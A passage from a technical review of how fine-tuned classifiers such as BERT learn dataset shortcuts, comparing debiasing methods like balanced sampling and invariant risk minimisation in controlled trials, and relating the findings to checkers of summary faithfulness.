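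Retraining only the last layer did not help on inference, but it was the best method on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. The published benchmark for the same method with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%, so the automatic groups worked about as well. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The patterns covered all eight identity groups marked by annotators except "male" and "female".

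The value of UNMASK's more elaborate search for patterns depends on the debiasing method. With last-layer retraining, simpler methods did worse than UNMASK. Groups based on single words that correlate with the label gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical tests. With a product of experts, the single words did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

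UNMASK found no shortcuts in sentiment classification. The statistical tests selected ten patterns in each of two datasets of film reviews, nearly all of them lists of positive or negative words. Five in one dataset and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and removing them barely changed BERT's predictions. Debiasing with these patterns did not help either, as accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 92.07% to 91.85% with last-layer retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because sentiment words are part of the task. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they would replace a word such as "stupid" with another criticism. The result therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but not that it ignored sentiment words in general. These findings come from a single training run per dataset.

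The verification step does not show whether a cue is legitimate. One of the ten "shortcuts" on CivilComments is the presence of insults such as "idiot". This cue had the largest effect on both classifiers, but it is reasonable evidence of toxicity. The edits are also imperfect. Of 100 passing edits that were checked, 94 kept the correct label, and a single edit may change several patterns at once.

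A pattern must also be expressible as code. Length, line breaks, stock endings and word overlap all qualify, but a general impression of machine-like style does not. Finding the pattern may not be enough to balance the data. UNMASK could easily propose "contains a double space" for the arXiv abstracts in M4, but every human abstract there has one, so no balanced sample exists.

### Applying these methods to summaries

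None of the trials in this section debiased a faithfulness checker trained on summaries. UNMASK's trials and the inference, toxicity and sentiment experiments used no summary data, though some trials on machine-text detection included scientific abstracts among other genres. Of the tasks tested, FEVER is the most similar to checking the faithfulness of summaries.

The closest work on summaries is *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021). It splits the faithfulness score into the effect of the document and the effect of the "language prior", which is how plausible the wording is regardless of the document. Subtracting the second effect improved agreement with human judgements on three summary datasets. The method resembles a product of experts in which a bias model accounts for what can be predicted from the summary alone. However, it is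 a scoring formula rather than a fine-tuned classifier, so the results do not show whether debiased training would work.

Word overlap would be the hardest shortcut to handle, because a checker has to compare the words of the summary with those of the document. In one experiment, researchers trained RoBERTa-large only on inference pairs with high overlap, with the labels balanced so that overlap did not predict them. The model did well on similar pairs but lost accuracy on pairs with low overlap, which require it to recognise paraphrases. A checker trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries, which copy heavily from the articles, could fail on abstractive summaries for the same reason, even after debiasing had removed the link between overlap and the label.

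## Trials with a bias of known strength

Cross-dataset tests cannot show how much of a drop in accuracy is due to a shortcut, because published datasets differ in many ways. Researchers who set the strength of the bias themselves can hold everything else constant, so any drop comes from the change in the bias.

Researchers can create a bias of known strength by inserting a cue into the texts, such as a token that accompanies one label, or by selecting texts so that an existing property, such as their source, correlates with the label. Insertion gives exact control over the cue, while selection is more realistic because it leaves the texts as people wrote them. With selection, however, the researchers don't know which traces of the source the classifier picks up.

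### A four-to-one correlation

Tan and colleagues used selection. Three of their datasets have two real sources:

| Dataset | Label | Sources | Texts selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC, clinical notes | Drug abuse | Two institutions | 2,162 |
| MIMIC-Location, clinical notes | Death in hospital | Emergency and other admissions | 1,697 |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Synthetic text and posts from a white supremacist forum | 6,996 |

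Three more datasets each use an attribute instead of the source: the patient's sex, whether an online comment mentions Black people, and whether an inference pair from MNLI comes from fiction.

Half of the selected texts have each label and half come from each source. In the training data, 80% of the texts from one source are positive and 20% of those from the other. Tan and colleagues measure the correlation as

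log α = log₁₀ [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)]

This value is −0.6 in training, a ratio of about one to four. In the test sets it ranges from −1 (one to ten) through 0 (no correlation) to 1 (ten to one), and a value of 0.6 exactly reverses the training ratio. The overall shares of labels and sources stay the same throughout, so neither can explain a change in accuracy.

They fully fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds, drawing a new selection of texts for each. On test data with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy was high from the start of training. On test data with the correlation reversed, it rose slowly or fell during training. They saved ten checkpoints in each run, and accuracy on the reversed data did not come close to accuracy on the other test data at any of them. Stopping early therefore would not have closed this gap, even if the developer could have used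 the reversed data to choose a checkpoint.

### Accuracy falls almost in a straight line

Across the test sets, worst-group accuracy followed log α closely. A straight-line fit explained 86%, 94% and 97% of its variation in the three datasets with real sources.

The groups in this result are almost certainly the two sources, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the classifier's accuracies on the two. If each group were a combination of label and source, changing the mix of groups would not have changed a fixed classifier's accuracy within any group, apart from sampling noise, and worst-group accuracy would have stayed flat.

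With that reading, the near-straight line is simple arithmetic. Let s be the share of test texts in which the source points to the correct label, as it mostly did in training. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on those texts and b its accuracy on the rest. If the two sources are equally difficult,

accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The share s is 0.91 when log α is −1, 0.80 at the training value, 0.50 with no correlation, 0.20 when the training correlation is reversed, and 0.09 at the opposite end of the range. A classifier that used only the source would have a = 1 and b = 0, and its accuracy would fall from 0.80 at the training value to 0.20 at the reversal. A classifier that ignored the source would have a = b, and its accuracy would be the same at every value of α.

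Tan and colleagues recommend running such a series of tests before deployment, fitting the line, and then using it to estimate accuracy from the correlation in incoming data. Measuring accuracy once for each combination of label and source would give the same information, because a developer can calculate accuracy on any mix from those four numbers. Either way, estimating the correlation in new data requires some labelled texts.

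### In-distribution accuracy as a guide

Accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy on the reversed data. Among the five runs on a dataset, those with similar scores on familiar data had very different scores after the reversal. The formula shows how this can happen. Take two classifiers:

| | a | b | Familiar data (s = 0.8) | Reversed data (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies more on the source | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
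| Relies less on the source | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

These invented classifiers are tied on a held-out split and 21 points apart on the reversed data.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on standard language tasks and tested them on other datasets for the same tasks. On most tasks, the models that did better on familiar data also did better on the other datasets. The exception was MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, where the correlation was negative. Yang and colleagues suggest that small test sets may be responsible. Another possible reason is that one of the other datasets was HANS, where word overlap is misleading, so a model that relied on overlap would lose more accuracy there.

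*GLUE-X* compares models that range from weak to strong, and a stronger encoder tends to be better at everything. Tan and colleagues compared repeated runs of one encoder on data where one cue had reversed, and such runs hardly differ in ability. In-distribution accuracy is thus a reasonable way to reject a weak encoder but a poor way to choose between two classifiers with nearly the same score, especially if the data contain a shortcut.

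### Methods compared under reversal

Tan and colleagues then compared standard training with 17 other methods on the reversed data. The table gives the main results as accuracy on the source with the lower score. LISA, which the earlier trials did not include, blends pairs of training examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average | Average, attribute datasets |
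|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
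| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The remaining nine methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 on the datasets with real sources. Simply balancing labels and sources did best, and the next two, LISA and last-layer retraining, also use balanced sampling.

The gain from balancing varied widely between datasets. It was 10 points on hospital deaths and 7 to 10 on hate speech, but only 4 on drug abuse, where standard training already did well. Notes about drug abuse usually name the drug, which is a strong content cue.

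Results also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation over five runs that was typically 0.02 to 0.06 and reached 0.09 for last-layer retraining and group DRO on hospital deaths. Even with that much variation, a 10-point gain is probably real. Downsampling's one-point lead over upsampling on the source datasets is not meaningful, though downsampling also won on all three attribute datasets, by 5 to 7 points. Differences of a point or two among the other methods are too small to show which is better.

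When predicting hospital deaths, even the balanced classifiers scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. They had stopped relying on the source but had learned very little else that helped them predict deaths. Predicting a death from notes written in the first 48 hours is hard, and the training set had only about 1,000 texts.

Another of Tan and colleagues' measures shows what balancing changed. The area under the precision–recall curve depends on how well a classifier ranks positive texts above negative ones, without using a threshold. They calculated it for all reversed test texts together and also separately within each source:

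| Area under the precision–recall curve | Sources together | Within each source |
|---|---|---|
| Source datasets, standard training | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Source datasets, downsampling | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Attribute datasets, standard training | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Attribute datasets, downsampling | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Among texts from the same source, the biased classifier ranked texts as well as the balanced one. It had learned the content, but it also raised the scores of nearly all texts from one source and lowered those from the other. This matches the worked example of a source cue and a content cue, in which the classifier adds the log-odds of the two. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, by contrast, a shortcut that is almost always right stops the network from learning the real rule. Tan and colleagues' shortcut was wrong in 20% of the training texts, which was evidently often enough for BERT to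 learn something from the content.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, a user who knows the source of each new text could undo much of the damage by setting a separate threshold for each source.

### Nine settings in which invariance helps

By contrast, invariant risk minimisation worked well in the trial by Grunenwald and colleagues. They created shortcuts in three ways in each of three datasets, which cover the helpfulness of book reviews, the topic of news articles and the genre of films (thriller or romance).

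- In the first, the label determines an inserted token, as in the book-review experiment in which standard training fell to an accuracy of 0.12.
- In the second, a hidden variable influences the label and also determines the token, with some noise. The token and the label are then correlated although neither causes the other.
- The third uses selection and inserts nothing. Helpful reviews mostly have high star ratings, each news topic mostly has articles of a certain length, and descriptions of romances are mostly long while those of thrillers are short.

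The shortcut indicates the correct label in, for example, 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, it always indicates the wrong label. The table shows test accuracy, first for standard training and then for invariant risk minimisation.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token set by the label | 0.117 → 0.672 | 0.417 → 0.798 | 0.147 → 0.728 |
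| Token set by a hidden variable | 0.501 → 0.638 | 0.244 → 0.699 | 0.622 → 0.691 |
| Selection of texts | 0.544 → 0.721 | 0.756 → 0.836 | 0.209 → 0.701 |

The gains ranged from 6.9 to 58.1 points. On familiar data, the method lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points because it gave up a cue that works there. The benefit tended to grow with the difference in the shortcut's reliability between the two environments, and disappeared when the shortcut was equally reliable in both.

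The nine wins also depend on the settings. In the experiments with a token set by the label, Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels, which makes the content less reliable and the shortcut more useful. They also tried clean labels in a preliminary search for a good penalty. With clean labels, standard training reached 0.807 on news topics with a token set by the label, while invariant risk minimisation reached 0.733 with a penalty weight of 100, the value they later used. In the same search, standard training beat every version of the method in all 12 comparisons with a hidden variable, although they write that the method was consistently better. The search averages over two strengths of correlation, so it is not an exact repeat of the main experiment, but it suggests that the middle row of the table is the least secure.

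The method also helped with a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. On the ten pairs of professions in which gender correlated with profession, it raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% on data with the correlation reversed, and every pair improved. With actors' names in 5% of film reviews, the gain was negligible at the best penalty (0.745 against 0.739). A stronger penalty reduced the influence of the names but overcorrected on positive reviews. Adam Sandler's name had been associated with negative reviews in training, but it now made the classifier more accurate on positive ones.

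### Why the two trials disagree

The shortcut predicted the correct label for about 80% of the training texts both in Tan and colleagues' study and in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments with environments at 70% and 90%, so its average strength does not explain the disagreement.

How the researchers built the environments probably matters most. Tan and colleagues treated each source as an environment. A classifier that recognises the source perfectly and adjusts its predictions to the label rate there (20% or 80%) gives correct probabilities within both sources, so its invariance penalty is zero. In the worked example, its average loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for a classifier that uses only the content. Invariant risk minimisation would therefore favour the shortcut, however large the penalty weight. Grunenwald and colleagues built environments that each contain the shortcut at a different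 strength. No single level of reliance on the shortcut is right for both environments, so relying on it can incur a penalty.

They note that in tasks where the label gives rise to the text, the best predictor changes when the share of each label changes between environments. They kept those shares equal, but in Tan and colleagues' data the difference in label shares between sources is the bias itself.

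The same issue affects Tan and colleagues' version of group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worse source. In the worked example, the shortcut classifier has a loss of 0.42 in both sources, so it still beats the content-only classifier. Group DRO can reject the shortcut when the groups are combinations of label and source, as in the more successful trials on CivilComments. The score of 0.57 here is therefore little evidence of how well group DRO works with those groups.

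The trials also differ in how the researchers chose the settings. Tan and colleagues used validation data that had the same correlation as the training data. This is realistic, but it favours settings that keep the shortcut, which makes invariant risk minimisation look weak. In two of the datasets with real sources, it led to a penalty weight of only 1.9. On the drug-abuse notes, the chosen settings delayed the full penalty until step 3,211, but the run ended after 500 steps. Grunenwald and colleagues chose their weight of 100 by accuracy on reversed data, which helped the method but which a developer would not normally have.

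The studies also differ in how much of the model they trained. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear layer on top of it, with 70,000 to 101,000 texts. Tan and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's weights, in most cases with fewer than 5,000 texts. A large network can fit so few texts almost perfectly, which may keep the penalty low without removing the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite research indicating this risk and leave full fine-tuning for later work.

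Finally, the size of the gains depends partly on how completely the shortcut is reversed. After Tan and colleagues' reversal, the source still matches the right label in 20% of texts. In most of Grunenwald and colleagues' tests, the shortcut is always wrong. A classifier that relied on it completely would score 0.20 in the first case and zero in the second, so removing the shortcut can raise the score more in the second. This difference makes the gains larger but cannot explain why a method works in one trial and not in the other.

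Repeating Grunenwald and colleagues' experiment with a fully fine-tuned encoder, and choosing the penalty without looking at reversed data, would show how much each difference contributes. Their existing results show that invariant risk minimisation can work with suitable environments. Tan and colleagues' results are the better guide for a developer whose only known groups are the sources.

### Planted markers and concepts in language models

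Generative language models also learn planted shortcuts. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned models on film reviews, with a marker on every negative review. The smallest model's accuracy fell from about 0.88 to 0.51 on balanced test data, in which half of the reviews with each label carried the marker. Its accuracy was 83 percentage points higher when the marker pointed to the right label than when it pointed to the wrong one. These figures imply accuracies of about 0.93 and 0.10, so the model had almost stopped using its existing ability to do the task.

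Fine-tuning fewer weights did not solve the problem. On CivilComments, Sun and Troitskii compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, using added matrices of five sizes. With larger matrices, LoRA reached similar accuracy to full fine-tuning and relied on the shortcut about as much. With small ones, the gap between groups was sometimes narrower, but only because the model had learned the task less well. They cite two related studies from 2025. Salles, Goyal and colleagues concluded that a few spurious tokens can be used to manipulate a model fine-tuned with LoRA, and Wang, Dong and colleagues concluded that spurious correlations undermine hallucination detection.

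A shortcut need not be a particular word. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, planted concepts, such as "food" in restaurant reviews. ChatGPT marked which texts mention the concept in most of their datasets. They then removed the texts that mention it but have the less common sentiment, so that, for example, every remaining review that mentioned food was positive. To measure the effect, they calculated

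bias = (accuracy gain from the concept on positive texts) − (accuracy gain from the concept on negative texts)

A classifier that ignores the concept has a bias of zero. A classifier that uses the concept as evidence of a positive label becomes more accurate on positive texts and less accurate on negative ones, so its bias is positive.

They fully fine-tuned DistilBERT on the original and the altered data. Average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.3% on test texts with the concept, balanced by label, and from 78.1% to 76.6% on texts without it. Part of the loss may come from having less training data, but the concept accounts for at least some of the difference.

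| Concept "food" | Bias, original → altered data | Accuracy on texts with the concept, % |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, two labels | 3.4 → 3.9 | 97.1 → 97.6 |
| CeBaB, five labels | −0.7 → 14.9 | 74.1 → 58.1 |

The same kind of alteration had almost no effect on Yelp but a severe effect on CeBaB. Deciding whether a Yelp review is positive is easy, so a further cue helps the classifier little. CeBaB requires a harder choice among five ratings and has far fewer training texts. These results fit the general finding that a shortcut does the most harm when the label is hard to predict from the content.

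Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove biases that were already in the original data. Hiding the ten words most closely linked to each concept reduced the average bias only from 4.9 to about 4.4 points. Other words express the same concept, and the encoder represents them in similar ways, so hiding a list of words is a weak defence against a shortcut that involves meaning. Downsampling reduced the bias to 3.4 points. Having ChatGPT write the concept into texts with the under-represented label reduced it to 2.7 points and slightly raised accuracy on texts with the concept.

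Planting the bias in a prompt had less effect than planting it in training data. When eight examples in GPT-3.5's prompt linked the concept to one sentiment, average accuracy on texts with the concept was only 0.4 points lower than with balanced examples. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples are not enough to form a strong shortcut.

### Are larger models less affected?

Zhou and colleagues report similar patterns for LLaMA 2, with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned with LoRA, and for the much smaller DistilBERT. This limited evidence does not clearly show that larger models are less affected by dataset bias.

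*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested instruction-following instead of classification. It trained Llama models of three sizes on data in which a spurious feature was present at a rate of 10% or 90%. The table shows accuracy for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation.

| Parameters | Supervised, 90% | Preference optimisation, 10% | Preference optimisation, 90% |
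|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.338 | 0.374 | 0.358 |
| 8 billion | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.372 |
| 70 billion | 0.314 | 0.424 | 0.382 |

With supervised fine-tuning and the strong bias, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest. With preference optimisation, the largest model had the highest accuracy at both rates, but its accuracy also fell the most when the bias became stronger, by 4.2 points compared with 1.6 for the smallest. These differences are small and come from a single task.

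*GLUE-X* tested models on ordinary changes of dataset, where the strength of the bias is unknown. The small, base and large versions of T5, with 61 to 738 million parameters, lost nearly the same share of their accuracy on new data (26.5%, 26.8% and 26.3%). The large version still scored higher on new data than the small one (63.9 against 58.0) because it started from a higher score. RoBERTa benefited modestly from size, as the large version lost 24.8% and the base version 26.2%.

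All of these models are older than the best current ones. A larger model may also need less fine-tuning, or none, and without fine-tuning it cannot pick up the bias of a fine-tuning set. It loses that advantage once a developer trains it on the biased data.

### How realistic are planted biases?

Inserting tokens is a crude way to create a bias. Grunenwald and colleagues insert them before every "the", "of" and similar word, so the cue recurs throughout the text and is unrelated to the content. They acknowledge that natural shortcuts, such as differences in style or vocabulary, are more diffuse and harder to separate from the task.

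Trials that only select texts avoid this objection, and they also found large effects. In Tan and colleagues' MNLI experiment, the cue was whether a pair of sentences came from fiction, which cannot be identified from any single word. After the reversal, the classifier scored 0.36 with standard training and 0.63 with downsampling. This was by far their largest dataset, with over 37,000 training examples, so more data with the same bias had not solved the problem. Grunenwald and colleagues' film-genre classifier fell to 0.21 with length alone as the cue, and length is a natural cue in many summary datasets.

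A perfect marker like Sun and Troitskii's is not unrealistic. In two of the arXiv subsets, accidental double spaces in the human abstracts separate the classes almost as well.

The reversal is less typical of real use. When a classifier is applied to text from another journal or news site, a formatting cue is more likely to vanish or become uninformative than to become linked to the opposite label. If the cue still occurs but has no link to the label, s is 0.50, and accuracy falls half as much as it would under Tan and colleagues' reversal. Scores on reversed data are a better measure of how much a classifier relies on the shortcut than of its accuracy in use, which they usually underestimate.

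### Applying the results to summaries

None of these trials used summary data, but the strengths of their biases can be compared with those in summary datasets. In an equal mixture of SummEval and Polytope, consistent summaries would be about 14 times as common in the SummEval half as in the Polytope half. That correlation is stronger than any Tan and colleagues tested, and far stronger than the four-to-one ratio in their training data. The tasks in RAGTruth differ less. Among Llama-2 7B's responses, hallucinations are about 1.9 times as common in data-to-text as in summaries.

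Faithfulness checking also resembles the trials with the largest losses. The classifier has to compare two texts, as in MNLI, and the evidence is hard to find, whereas the outlet or the summariser may be easy to recognise. If a developer pools such datasets, the checker is likely to learn the share of faithful summaries in each dataset unless the labels within it are balanced. Treating each dataset as an environment for invariant risk minimisation would repeat the set-up that failed. The developer would need environments that have the same share of faithful summaries but differ in how well a given cue, such as word overlap, predicts faithfulness.

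A direct trial would be fairly easy to run with the human-labelled summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. A researcher could select training sets in which 80% of the summaries from one collection and 20% from the other are faithful, fine-tune a checker, and measure its accuracy on each of the four combinations of label and collection. Swapping the two collections and repeating the trial would show whether one is harder to check. Tan and colleagues tested only one direction and recommend testing both.

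For machine-text detection, such a trial could vary how strongly the label is linked to the journal, topic or genre. It could not vary the link between the label and the generator, because the reversed test set would need human-written texts that came from the generator.
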